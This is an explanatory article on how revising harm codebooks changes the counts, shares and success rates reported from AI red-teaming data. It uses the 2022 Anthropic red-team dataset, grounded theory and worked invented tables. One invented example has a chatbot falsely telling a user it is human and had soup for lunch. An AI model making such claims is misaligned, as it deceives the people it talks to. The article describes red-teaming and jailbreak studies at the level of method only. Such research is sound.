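# Codebook Revision in AI Red Teaming and the Comparability of Harm Counts

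## Codes, codebooks and counts in red-team data

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It began in military war games, where one team played the enemy, and later spread to computer security. In AI red teaming, people or programs try to make an AI system misbehave, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to commit a crime. Analysts then sort the attempts into categories of harm and count them. They choose or write the list of categories, and often revise it as new material arrives. A revision can raise or lower a count even when the AI system and the attacks on it stay the same.

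Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. They argue that practitioners construct harm in these evaluations when they choose prompts, categories and metrics, rather than discovering something fixed. The rest of this section covers those choices in the order an analyst meets them.

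### An attempt as a record

An attempt is one recorded try at making an AI system misbehave, usually the transcript of a conversation. One well-documented early collection comes from the AI developer Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attempts, collected from 324 crowdworkers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. Before each conversation, the tester wrote a short description of their plan. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and after each turn the tester picked the more harmful of two replies. At the end, the tester rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Testers were instructed to keep each attempt to a single topic, and the instructions did not define harm.

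The published record includes the transcript, the plan, the rating, the model's type and size, the crowdwork platform and an anonymous number for the tester. It also includes scores from a second model, which the team trained on the testers' choices to estimate how harmless a reply is. None of these fields records the kind of harm. Someone has to read the transcript to add that, and reviewers did so only for a small random sample.

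*Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) reproduces a record that shows why classifying these exchanges takes judgement. A tester asks how to shame a fat friend into losing weight. The assistant declines twice, and the tester gives the attempt a 0. A reader could classify the record as bullying, an insult about someone's body or discrimination.

### Codes and codebooks

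A code is a label with a written definition that an analyst attaches to an attempt. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for safety training, has a code for "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior". The definition covers immoral but non-violent conduct, such as lying, cheating and spreading rumours. Without it, two readers could easily disagree about whether a rumour belongs under that code.

The codebook is the full list of codes at a given date, with their definitions, examples and rules of use. A coder is the person or language model that applies it. A harm category is a code or group of codes that names a kind of harm and appears as a number in the results.

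These terms come from qualitative research, which more often analyzes interviews or online posts. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026), a study of posts about financial scams, used a codebook of labels, definitions, instructions and examples. Four coders applied it to 500 posts while the team continued to revise it.

A team can build a codebook from the data by starting without a list, writing a narrow code for whatever turns up, and grouping the codes later. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming, grouped 266 such codes into 31 categories. The final groups can be much broader than the first codes. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), one early code recorded that a language model had been given the role of a proficient red-teaming engineer, along with principles and examples. The analysts consolidated codes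 this narrow into dimensions such as "attack target and surface".

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) developed their codes from the data, using replies in a related Anthropic dataset that crowdworkers had preferred as the less harmful option. They read 400 conversations, settled on three codes for the replies (acceptable, unhelpful, harmful), and then applied them to about 4,200 more. Only 11.8% of the replies were coded acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were coded unhelpful, meaning they were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, and 43.7% were coded harmful.

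Other teams start from a ready-made list. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026), a study of building websites through requests to an AI, took 26 harm categories from earlier literature, then removed those that did not fit, merged some of the rarer ones and added new codes over three passes. A ready-made list makes results easier to compare with those of others who use it, but it has no category for harms its writers did not foresee. A list built from the data fits that data better, but its categories depend on which material the analysts happened to read first.

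Ganguli and colleagues drew their 20 topic tags, which are codes under another name, from published taxonomies of language-model harms, technology companies' content-moderation guidelines, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations in the dataset. Milder conversations presumably had less influence on the tags.

The same team also placed all the attempts on a two-dimensional map, with similar transcripts close together, and named the clusters by hand. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a September 2022 memo summarizing the research, reproduces the map. The map has separate names for profanity, profane jokes, offensive jokes and racist language, where the tag list has one tag, "Hate speech & offensive language".

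The friend-shaming attempt can be classified differently depending on which list a coder uses. Harandizadeh and colleagues later mapped both sets of labels to five broad risk groups from another benchmark. They placed the cluster name "insults based on physical characteristics" in the group for discrimination and hateful content, but the tag "Bullying & harassment" in the group for malicious uses.

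### Count, share and success rate

Three figures commonly describe a harm category. The count is the number of attempts in the category. The share is that count divided by the total number of attempts. The success rate is the fraction of the category's attempts that a judge rated successful. The judge may be the tester, another person, a classifier or a language model.

They need not change together. The table below uses invented numbers for a "fraud" category in two rounds. A round is one period of red teaming with its own testers, target model and instructions.

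| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 200 | 500 |
| Fraud attempts (count) | 40 | 60 |
| Share of all attempts | 20% | 12% |
| Successful fraud attempts | 20 | 24 |
| Success rate | 50% | 40% |

The fraud count rose by half because there was more testing, while fraud's share of the total fell by almost half because the testers spent more of their effort on other things. More fraud attempts succeeded, but the success rate fell. That rate comes closest to describing the model, although it would also fall if the second team of testers were less skilled.

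Counts and shares also diverge in the Anthropic data. Harandizadeh and colleagues could categorize 15,453 attempts against the prompted model, which had seen example conversations with a well-behaved assistant, and they put 6,717 of these (43%) under malicious uses. For the model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they put 2,839 of 5,680 (50%) there. The RLHF model's count is less than half as large, but its share is higher. Ganguli and colleagues had collected far more attempts against the prompted model because they needed them as training data, so the counts mostly reflect that decision.

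A success rate also depends on the lowest rating that the judge counts as success. Of the 38,961 attempts, 23% succeeded if only a rating of 4 counts, and 34% if a 3 is enough. Under the stricter rule, the category rates, calculated from Harandizadeh and colleagues' table, were 28% for malicious uses, 21% for discrimination and hateful content, and 18% for information hazards, which here meant requests for private information.

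People who reuse the data can use an entirely different judge. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* describes a fixed test of 995 items drawn from the 2022 conversations, in which a safety classifier decides whether a model's reply is safe. The lab lists the test as saturated, so it no longer distinguishes well between current models.

### Choices that fix a count in advance

Before anyone revises a codebook, analysts have made several choices that determine how large a category can get. One is the unit that receives a code, which can be a single message, a whole conversation, or a campaign (a series of conversations in which a tester pursues one idea).

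Ganguli and colleagues coded conversations. *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reused Anthropic's conversations but kept only the tester's opening message, and only where the tester had reported high success. It then used a classifier to put each message into one of seven harm classes and filtered out messages that were too similar. If a conversation opens with an innocent question about chemistry and reaches explosives in the third turn, only a coder who reads the whole transcript will file it under weapons.

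Counting campaigns instead of attempts sharply shrinks some categories. Some crowdworkers, who were paid per completed task, reused a template that asked for an insulting term for some group starting with a given letter, changing the group and the letter each time. Harandizadeh and colleagues found a cluster of 172 attempts that followed this pattern. Counted as campaigns, these might number no more than the people who used the template. The effect extends beyond one category, since about 50 of the roughly 300 testers produced some 80% of all attempts.

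Harm counts also depend on how many labels each attempt can receive. If each attempt gets one label, the category counts add up to the total number of attempts and the shares to 100%. Allowing several labels can push these sums higher, but it also records harms that tend to accompany others. Many teams cap the number of labels. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of reported AI incidents, coders kept only the two most severe harms when an incident involved more. Under that rule, a mild harm that usually occurs alongside serious ones will look rarer than it is.

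In the 2022 tagging, each of three reviewers could give a transcript up to two tags, so one transcript could have six. An analyst who counts a transcript under every tag that any reviewer chose will get higher counts than one who requires two reviewers to agree on a tag. When Harandizadeh and colleagues reused these tags, they kept only the first on each transcript.

Some attempts fit none of a codebook's categories. The codebook may have an "other" code for them, or coders may have to pick the nearest match, which inflates the real categories with poor fits. Harandizadeh and colleagues used a clustering program that could leave attempts unassigned, and it did so for 11,365 of them, or 29%. Including the unassigned attempts in the denominator lowers the share of malicious uses on the prompted model from 43% to 31%.

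Different groupings of the same data can also give different counts for a category that sounds clear. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attempts to extract personal information, such as addresses and phone numbers. Harandizadeh and colleagues clustered the same dataset and found 1,713.

### The tagging study of 2022

For a follow-up experiment, Ganguli and colleagues randomly sampled 500 attempts on each of two 52-billion-parameter models, the prompted one and the RLHF one. Three reviewers read each transcript, rated the attack's success on the same scale from 0 to 4, and chose up to two of the 20 tags. Because the samples were the same size, a difference in count between the models was also a difference in share, unlike in the full dataset.

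A bar chart showed the number of attempted and successful attacks under each tag. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour, and bullying and harassment. Among these five, attacks aimed at non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, and Ganguli and colleagues suggested this was perhaps because they were subtler. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organized crime, and animal abuse were less common. "Other" was also common, which the team took as a sign that no fixed set of tags was likely to be complete.

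The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Ganguli and colleagues measured this with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters that allows for lucky matches. If P is the proportion of pairs of ratings that agree and C is the proportion that would agree by chance, then

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The chance term depends on how often raters use each answer. Suppose raters call 35% of attacks successful, which is about the rate the testers reported. Two people guessing at that rate would both say "success" 12% of the time and both say "failure" 42% of the time, so they would agree on roughly 54% of attacks by chance.

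On the five-point scale, kappa among the three reviewers and the original tester was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55, the highest value, when they also left out the tester. Part of the first rise is expected, because Fleiss's kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as heavily as one between 0 and 4. By a common convention, values above 0.6 are substantial and those below 0.2 are poor or slight. Ganguli and colleagues called their own results poor to fair. With the 35% assumed above, a kappa of 0.49 means that about 77% of pairs of ratings agree, so the bars for successful attacks depended a good deal on who did the rating. The paper gives no kappa for the tags.

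Low agreement can remove a category from the results. Harandizadeh and colleagues used a two-rater version of kappa to check their automatic sorting against the human tags. Agreement was low for two of their five risk groups, misinformation and harms from the interaction between person and chatbot. They dropped both groups from further analysis, which removed 3,579 attempts.

Despite these weaknesses, both sets of bars in the 2022 chart used the same list of tags. Suppose instead that, after tagging the 500 attempts on the prompted model, the team had added a new tag for something that kept turning up under "Other". This would have followed constant comparison, the qualitative research practice of checking new items against old ones and adjusting the codes. The reviewers would then have used the longer list to tag the 500 attempts on the RLHF model. That model's "Other" bar would probably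 have been shorter, with a new bar beside it, even if testers had attacked both models in the same way and got the same answers. In that case, a reader comparing the charts would have seen an apparent difference between the models that came only from the change in tags.

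## How comparing and memo-writing change a codebook

Researchers who code interviews or field notes often add a code partway through, as the imagined reviewers did with the 2022 tags. They follow a procedure called constant comparison, which dates from the 1960s, when the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss studied how hospital staff treated dying patients. *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965) described the procedure in four stages and became a chapter of the pair's 1967 book, *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*. A grounded theory is an explanation that researchers build from their data, instead of testing a hypothesis they started with.

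Glaser designed the method for finding categories, and he warned against using the same study to test claims about them. The analyst collects too little data for a test and codes it too incompletely. Glaser also didn't expect two analysts working separately on the same data to get the same results. A red team that borrows the method usually wants to publish numbers, so it has to add steps that Glaser's analyst could skip.

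### Glaser's four stages

The analyst begins by comparing incidents. An incident is a single event in the notes, such as a nurse's remark about a patient, and it can go into as many categories as apply. In the hospital study, the category "social loss" covered remarks in which nurses considered how great a loss a death would be to the patient's family, occupation or society, such as "He was so young". Before coding an incident, the analyst compares it with earlier incidents in the same category, usually from memory. The notes should show which group each incident came from. In red teaming, that could be the round or the target model.

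The analyst learns what a category contains by making these comparisons. Glaser and Strauss noticed that nurses could see a patient's age at once but learned about education only later, so their sense of how great a loss the patient's death would be could change. After coding a category three or four times, an analyst tends to have ideas that distract from the next incident. Glaser's rule at that point is to stop coding and write a memo.

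In the second stage, the analyst integrates the categories. The analyst can now compare each new incident with what is already known about the category, rather than with every earlier incident. In a codebook, a written definition records that knowledge. Using the definition saves time, but if it summarizes the early examples badly, coders will repeat the mistake in later incidents.

The third stage, delimiting, shortens the list of categories. The hospital researchers combined several arguments nurses gave for why a patient was better off dead into one category, "loss rationales". Categories also become saturated, which means that further incidents add nothing new to them. Glaser's analyst then stops coding incidents that repeat the pattern. Once the team knew that nurses started from age when they judged social loss, it could skip further remarks about age. It still coded exceptions, such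 as an 85-year-old woman whose death nurses considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality".

Finally, the analyst gathers the memos on each category and writes up the theory. The memos supply most of the content, and the analyst returns to the coded data to check a point or find an illustration. The stages overlap, so the analyst may still be comparing incidents while writing.

### What later authors changed

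Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, divided coding into three types. In open coding, the analyst breaks the data into pieces, compares them and gives similar pieces the same label. In axial coding, the analyst links categories to their subcategories and checks those links against the data. In selective coding, the analyst organizes the categories around one core category that represents the main subject of the study. A harm codebook does not need a core category, since its users mostly need a workable list of categories.

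For axial coding, Corbin and Strauss gave analysts a standard set of things to look for: the conditions behind an event, its context, what people did and what followed. They also wanted analysts to write memos from the first coding session onwards. Every concept is provisional at first, and the analyst discards it if further data do not confirm its relevance. They were more optimistic than Glaser about agreement between analysts, and thought that another researcher with the same perspective and rules, working in similar conditions, should arrive at the same general scheme. Two analysts could still count different numbers of incidents under the same general scheme.

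Glaser rejected these changes. According to *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology*, the collaboration broke down over Strauss and Corbin's 1990 book, *Basics of Qualitative Research*. Glaser responded in 1992 with a book subtitled *Emergence vs. Forcing*, and treated their version as a different method. "Forcing" means making data fit categories the analyst already had in mind, which is also a risk with a ready-made list of harms.

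Kathy Charmaz, another grounded theorist, divided coding more simply into initial and focused phases. *A Big Step Forward?* (2025), a study of Apple's privacy report for iPhone apps, shows how this works. The researchers first wrote as many codes as the participants' comments suggested, then eliminated, combined or subdivided them until they had a final codebook. An analyst who has already counted items under the initial codes will need to recount them after the second phase.

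### Six attempts and a split

In this invented example, an analyst is coding attempts to make a chatbot deceive people and starts with two codes. "Fake reviews" covers text falsely presented as a customer's opinion. "Impersonation" covers anything the chatbot writes or says as somebody else.

| | Attempt | First code | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tester asks for a glowing review of a café they have never visited, and gets it. | Fake reviews | Fake reviews |
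| 2 | The tester asks for an email from the head teacher cancelling Friday's homework, and gets it. | Impersonation | Impersonation |
| 3 | The assistant is playing a ship's captain. The tester asks in earnest whether a real person is typing, and the captain says yes. | Impersonation | Claims to be human |
| 4 | The tester asks for a note in a neighbour's name about a noisy parrot, and gets it. | Impersonation | Impersonation |
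| 5 | The tester asks what the assistant had for lunch. It says it had soup at its desk. | None fits | Claims to be human |
| 6 | The tester asks for a café review signed by a well-known local chef, and gets it. | Both fit | Impersonation |

In attempt 5, the assistant speaks as itself and claims to have eaten lunch. The attempt contains no review, and a coder in a hurry might choose "Impersonation" as the nearest match, even though the assistant isn't posing as anyone else.

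Comparing the attempt with earlier ones shows why that would be a mistake. In attempts 2 and 4, the tester leaves with a text that could fool a third person. In attempt 3, as in attempt 5, the assistant misleads the person it is talking to about what it is. "Impersonation" had therefore contained two different things since attempt 3, and its loose definition had hidden the difference. The analyst stops coding and writes a memo:

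> 12 March, after attempt 5. The model mentions having soup at its desk. This is closest to attempt 3, because both mislead the person in the chat, while 2 and 4 produce a text for misleading someone else. It doesn't fit Impersonation, because the model takes nobody's identity. I'm splitting the code. Impersonation keeps 2 and 4, and a new code, Claims to be human, gets 3 and 5. I thought about using a single Deception code, but then we couldn't see who is being misled. I'm not sure about role-play where the tester obviously knows it's a game, and I need more examples of it.

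Attempt 6 involves a review signed with a real chef's name, which fits both "Fake reviews" and "Impersonation". The analyst considers merging the codes because both cover texts with a false author, but keeps both because many fake reviews name nobody and the team wants to track reviews separately. The analyst then adds a rule that a text in a real person's name goes under "Impersonation", and records the rejected merge in a second memo.

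### Memos and codebook entries

A codebook entry is an instruction for coders. Lab Wiki's *Codebook & Team Coding*, a lesson on qualitative analysis, recommends that its rules cover when not to apply the code as well as when to apply it. The entry for the new code might read as follows:

> The code "Claims to be human" applies when the assistant tells the person in the chat that it is human or has had human experiences, such as eating soup for lunch. It does not apply to texts written in another person's name, which are coded as "Impersonation".

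A coder can use this entry without knowing that attempt 3 once belonged to a different code, or that the analyst considered a broad "Deception" code. The memo records that history, including the date, the attempts compared, the decision, the reason for it, the rejected alternative and the remaining doubt about role-play.

Memos in the original method cover more than this. Corbin and Strauss used them to track categories, their properties, hypotheses and questions for further research. Glaser suggested writing some memos directly on the field notes and using each incident to illustrate only one idea, so that the analyst would have to find new examples for the others.

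Someone who compares the old and new codebooks a year later can see that "Impersonation" became narrower and, if the team kept the old labels, which attempts moved. But they can't tell from the definitions or the transcripts why the team made the change. The team may have noticed a new kind of attempt, corrected a mistake, or wanted finer categories for its own purposes. Unless someone wrote the reason down elsewhere, the memo is the only record of it, and people are unlikely to remember such a small decision for a year.

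### How red-team researchers revised their codes

Two red-teaming studies describe their coding procedures in some detail. Both coded interviews with people who do red teaming rather than attack transcripts, so their codes show how researchers revise a codebook but not how often any harm occurred.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, and coded the interviews in four rounds. In Round A, two authors annotated three interviews together. One of those interviewees then joined them as a third coder because they valued his knowledge of some societal questions. In Round B, the three divided ten more interviews and worked separately. In Round C, they annotated two together, discussed their differences and wrote descriptions for many of the tags. In Round D, the first author annotated the remaining 13 alone.

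This produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 highlighted passages. The team grouped the tags into 16 categories and left some uncategorized. They described the tags as overlapping and "messy". For example, the category for participants' concerns has separate tags for "harms" and "specific harm", plus one for the word "harm" in quotation marks.

The team had annotated 15 of the 28 interviews by the time it wrote the descriptions. They later revisited the tags and interviews to settle their final categories, which suited their aim of building a theory. To count passages under each tag, they would also have had to check every early highlight against the later descriptions. They mostly avoided reporting how many participants held a view.

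In the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, the two researchers who conducted the 22 interviews each coded the first few independently and drafted a codebook. They compared the two codebooks, discussed the differences and merged them. As they coded the remaining transcripts, they refined definitions and went back to earlier transcripts "when necessary". They ended with 47 sub-codes under 21 parent codes. Going back when necessary can keep the themes of an interview study consistent, but if the results were counts, a reader would need to know which transcripts the researchers had revisited.

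For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, researchers reviewed 228 red-teaming works and found that their code for definitions of harm overlapped with their codes for worked examples and evaluation criteria. To revise it, two of them reread the published instructions with only this code in mind and recorded whether each text gave an explicit definition, a brief gloss or neither. Such a targeted pass takes much less effort than recoding everything, and it works when the team knows which code is at fault.

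Two further studies worked more directly from red-teaming attempts. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) coded participants' red-teaming documentation as well as interviews with them. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) asked people to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and coded the attempts themselves. Team members independently reviewed all the attempts and drafted codes, then refined and cross-checked the codes until they agreed on a final codebook. Inie and colleagues summarize the result as eight approaches, such as "Disguised Intent", under three themes, from 92 participants. These codes describe attack strategies, not harms, but a team could use the same procedure for harms.

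*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of ordinary chatbot use, gives the most explicit rules for revision. The researchers added a code only if a prompt fit the existing definitions poorly and at least two more prompts in the same batch had the same problem. They merged two codes if the prompts under them did not differ in any way the analysis would use. If a disagreement showed that a definition covered a case nobody had written it for, they changed the boundary, usually by adding an exclusion. They stopped revising when a whole batch led to no changes.

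The rule requiring two further prompts prevents codes with a single member. But a rare, serious harm might never turn up three times in one batch, so a red team would probably want an exception for severity.

### Old codes on early attempts

When a new category emerges after hundreds of pages of coding in a large study, Glaser advised against going back to code the earlier pages for it. The analyst should use the new category from that point on and see whether it becomes saturated. If it does, any incidents missed earlier would probably change the theory very little. If it does not, and the category is central, the analyst should go back.

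This advice saves much work when the goal is a theory, but it makes counts too low. Suppose a team adds a code after 600 of 1,000 attempts and finds 40 examples in the last 400. If the harm was equally common earlier, another 60 examples still have their old codes, and the team will report 40 instead of 100. Skipping repeats in saturated categories also lowers counts, especially for the most familiar harms. Glaser acknowledged in an endnote that an analyst who also wants to count incidents must code them.

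The six invented attempts show the same problem on a small scale. If nobody recodes attempt 3, "Impersonation" has four attempts instead of three, and "Claims to be human" has one instead of two.

Some teams recode all their data after revising the codebook. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interview study about attacks on machine-learning systems, researchers agreed on a final codebook and then coded all the transcripts and drawings again. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), language models coded 380 prompts that developers had given to coding agents. The researchers examined 179 disputed pairings of a prompt and a code, refined the definitions, and had fresh model sessions recode every prompt. A full recode takes far less human work when a language model does the coding. In the student study, the researchers revisited only the prompts they had coded before a definition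 changed.

Other teams avoid most of the problem by finalizing the codebook on a sample before labeling the full dataset. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates. Two researchers coded 1,882 messages by hand and revised the codebook until no new subcategories appeared. A language model then used it to label the whole dataset.

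Recoding also introduces differences that the codebook revision didn't cause. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a researcher froze the codebook, coded logs of participants' chats with an AI assistant, waited 21 days and recoded 50 of the logs without seeing the earlier labels. Positive agreement, which measures how consistently the two passes applied the same codes, was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the codebook and the coder were the same both times, some of the change that follows a revision will be ordinary inconsistency in coding.

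Coders can also apply the same definition more or less strictly. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), the original coders flagged any conversation where a misconception seemed plausible. The people who checked their work tended to flag only clear cases, although they considered the codebook reasonable. A stricter new coder could therefore lower a harm count even if the codebook stayed the same. A memo recording how earlier coders decided a few borderline cases would help the new coder apply the same threshold.

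### Collecting attempts to test a code

The analyst in the example wanted more cases of role-play. Looking for new data that can clarify or test a category is called theoretical sampling. Corbin and Strauss illustrate it with a researcher who wants to know what makes nursing work intense. The researcher might observe both intensive care units and home care for the contrast. A grounded theory chapter in *The SAGE Handbook of Qualitative Research in Psychology* (2010) likewise recommends letting early analysis guide later data collection.

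Inie and colleagues changed their data collection after the first interview. They realized that concrete examples made the conversation more productive, so they prioritized asking later participants for a live demonstration. The later interviews could therefore contain material that the first one lacked, regardless of which codes the team used.

In red teaming, the analyst might ask the next round's testers to start role-plays and question the characters about their lives. The count for "Claims to be human" would probably grow, even if the model and codebook stayed the same. Recoding the first round would not make the two rounds comparable, because the first testers never made those attempts. A team can reduce the problem by marking the attempts it requested to test a code and excluding them when comparing rounds.

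Testers' instructions may also affect attack success rates. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports 22,500 simulated attacks in which only the instructions to the attacking model varied. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm. If a team sharpens a definition in its codebook and then copies it into the testers' instructions, the success rate could fall even if the target model has not improved. The attackers were language models, so the size of the effect on human testers is uncertain.

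A new source of data can also change a codebook. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) coded Reddit posts, then incident reports, then chat logs, and updated its codebook along the way. One theme, AI exploiting young people's developmental vulnerability, appeared only in the chat logs, so a codebook built from the Reddit posts alone would have had no category for it.

### Automatic revision

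Language-model tools can now revise a codebook repeatedly without a human coder. In *LOGOS*, Pi, Yang and Nguyen (2025) describe one that writes codes for each piece of text, groups similar codes and merges those with nearly the same meaning. If a code appears fewer than six times, the tool replaces it with a broader code, or drops it if no broader code exists. On each later pass, the model recodes every text, mainly from the existing codebook, so the codes on early texts can change.

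Pi and colleagues ran ten passes on three collections of text. The codebook became smaller and a larger share of its codes was usable on new texts, but the codes described the texts less accurately and covered less of their content. In a harm codebook, the six-occurrence rule could remove a rare but serious harm or hide it inside a broader category. The tool's procedure doesn't include memo-writing, so a team using it would have to record the reasons for such changes separately.

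## What splitting, merging and renaming codes do to the counts

The seven basic ways to revise a codebook are to rename a code, add one, delete one, split one, merge several, move one under another parent, or redefine one. Analysts can convert the old counts into new ones with simple arithmetic after some of these changes, but others require someone to read the attempts again.

Statistical offices have the same problem when they revise their lists of industries and products. Statistics Canada distinguishes real changes, which alter what a category covers, from virtual changes, which alter only its title, number or wording. Real changes matter most for analysis, but a reader can't identify them from the names, because a red-teaming code can keep its name and cover different attempts, or get a new name and cover the same ones.

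### The seven operations

The table assumes that each attempt has one label, and that attempts go under "other" if they fit no named code.

| Operation | Definition | Can old counts alone give the new ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | The name changes, but the code covers the same attempts. | Yes. The count stays the same. |
| Add | A new code covers attempts that had no code of their own. | No. Someone has to read at least the attempts under "other". |
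| Delete | A code disappears, and its attempts go elsewhere. | Yes, if they all go to one place. Otherwise someone has to read them. |
| Split | Two or more new codes replace one, and together cover the same attempts. | No. Someone has to read the attempts under the old code. |
| Merge | One new code replaces two or more, and covers everything they covered. | Yes. The new count is the sum. |
| Move | A code keeps its definition but goes under another parent. | Yes. One parent loses the code's count and the other gains it. |
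| Redefine | A code keeps its name but covers different attempts. | No. Someone has to read attempts inside the code, outside it, or both. |

Deleting a code usually amounts to merging it with "other", because its attempts still need a label. When a code is redefined, the number of attempts to reread depends on whether the definition was narrowed or widened. If an analyst narrows a code that holds 50 of 200 attempts, only those 50 need rereading, since only they can leave the code. If the analyst widens it, the other 150 need rereading, since any of them might now belong there.

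The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) uses farm output to show why merging categories is easier than splitting them. If a country produces 50,000 tons of chickens and 20,000 tons of guinea fowl, a new category for both contains 70,000 tons. But a total of 2 million tons of wheat doesn't show how much of it is durum.

### Two hundred attempts under two versions

Suppose a team has 200 attempts with one label each. Version 1 of its codebook has five codes: self-harm (40 attempts), scams (30), impersonation (30), hate (50) and other (50). For version 2, the team makes four changes:

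- It splits self-harm into "suicide and self-harm" and "disordered eating".
- It merges scams and impersonation into "fraud".
- It narrows "hate" to attacks on a group, so that purely personal insults go under "other".
- It adds a code for drugs.

The team then recodes all 200 attempts. In the matrix below, each row is an old code and each column a new one.

| Version 1 | Suicide and self-harm | Disordered eating | Fraud | Hate | Drugs | Other | Old count |
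|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 28 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Scams | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Impersonation | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Hate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Other | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| New count | 28 | 17 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 35 | 200 |

Dividing each cell by its old count gives the share of an old code that ends up in each new one. Of the self-harm attempts, 0.7 stay under suicide and self-harm and 0.3 go to disordered eating. If O(i) is the count of old code i, and s(i, j) is the share of its attempts that go to new code j, the count of the new code is

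N(j) = O(1) × s(1, j) + O(2) × s(2, j) + … + O(5) × s(5, j).

Only two old codes contribute to disordered eating, so its count is 40 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.1 = 17. Two old codes also contribute to the new "other", so its count is 50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.5 = 35. The shares in each row add up to 1, so the total stays at 200.

The shares also show which changes require rereading transcripts. Every share in the rows for scams and impersonation is 0 or 1, so an analyst could fill in those rows from the two codebooks alone. The fractions in the other rows come from the transcripts, because the codebooks don't determine how the attempts divide. The 40 self-harm attempts, for example, could also have divided into 12 and 28.

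Even a count of zero can depend on reading the cases. The team knows that no scam belongs under disordered eating because it recoded everything. If it had skipped the 60 scams and impersonations, it would have had to assume this, and a single scam selling fake slimming pills could have made the assumption wrong.

These shares describe these 200 attempts. Applying them to another round would give only an estimate, because that round's self-harm attempts might include many more about eating. Taking the shares from a sample would also give only an estimate.

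Some organizations convert a split category without finding what share belongs in each new one. FAO's 2011 figure for Algeria's dates, 724,894 tons, did not separate fresh dates from dried ones. Its new list did, so FAO assigned the whole amount to fresh dates. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) maps datasets that label harm in at least ten incompatible ways onto six categories. If an old label spans two of those categories, the researchers record it under both and flag it, as they did with a Hausa dataset whose "offensive" label mixes hate speech and harassment.

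In the example, FAO's method would give 40 attempts for suicide and self-harm and none for disordered eating. Recording the label under both would give 40 for each. The real figures from the old self-harm code are 28 for suicide and self-harm and 12 for disordered eating. Double recording suits the language study because its researchers wanted to know which harms each dataset covers, which doesn't require counts that add up.

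### Reading only the totals

Readers of a safety report usually see the totals without the matrix. Suppose a developer publishes version 1 counts for one model and version 2 counts for its successor, and the transcripts are identical. A reader who matches categories by name would conclude that hate attempts had fallen by a fifth and self-harm attempts by 30%, and that testers had started asking about drugs.

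A more careful reader might add the counts for the two split codes back together and get 45 instead of 40, an apparent rise of 12.5%. The extra five attempts were coded as "other" in version 1. They might be requests for tips on skipping meals, which the first coders didn't regard as self-harm. Once the codebook has a code for disordered eating, these attempts move there along with the 12 from self-harm.

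FAO warns that a link from one old category to several new ones is easy to confuse with a many-to-many link, unless the analyst first identifies every related category. Here the change looks like a simple split if the analyst follows self-harm forward. The analyst can find the second source of disordered eating by tracing that category back to the old ones.

Readers are more likely to misinterpret the hate count, because the unchanged name gives them no reason to look for a new definition. The count for "Other" falls by only 15, although 25 attempts moved from it to more specific codes, because 10 former hate attempts moved into it. Leaving aside the merger, 47 of the 200 attempts changed category.

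The ranking of harms changes too. Under version 1, hate is the largest named category, followed by self-harm, with scams and impersonation tied for third. Under version 2, fraud comes first with 60 attempts, and hate is second. If a developer puts its safety work where the counts are highest, its priorities could shift because someone merged two codes.

Changing the codes can also change success rates. Suppose 20 of the original 50 hate attempts succeeded, a rate of 40%. If the model writes personal insults more readily than racist ones, the 10 attempts that moved to "other" might include 8 of those successes. The remaining 40 hate attempts would then have 12 successes, a rate of 30%, and the model would look safer even though its replies had not changed.

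Moving a code doesn't change its own count, but it can change how the parent categories rank. Suppose "harm to oneself" contains suicide/self-harm and disordered eating and totals 45, while "crime" contains fraud and drugs and totals 80. If the team moves drugs to "harm to oneself", the totals become 65 and 60, which makes "harm to oneself" the larger category.

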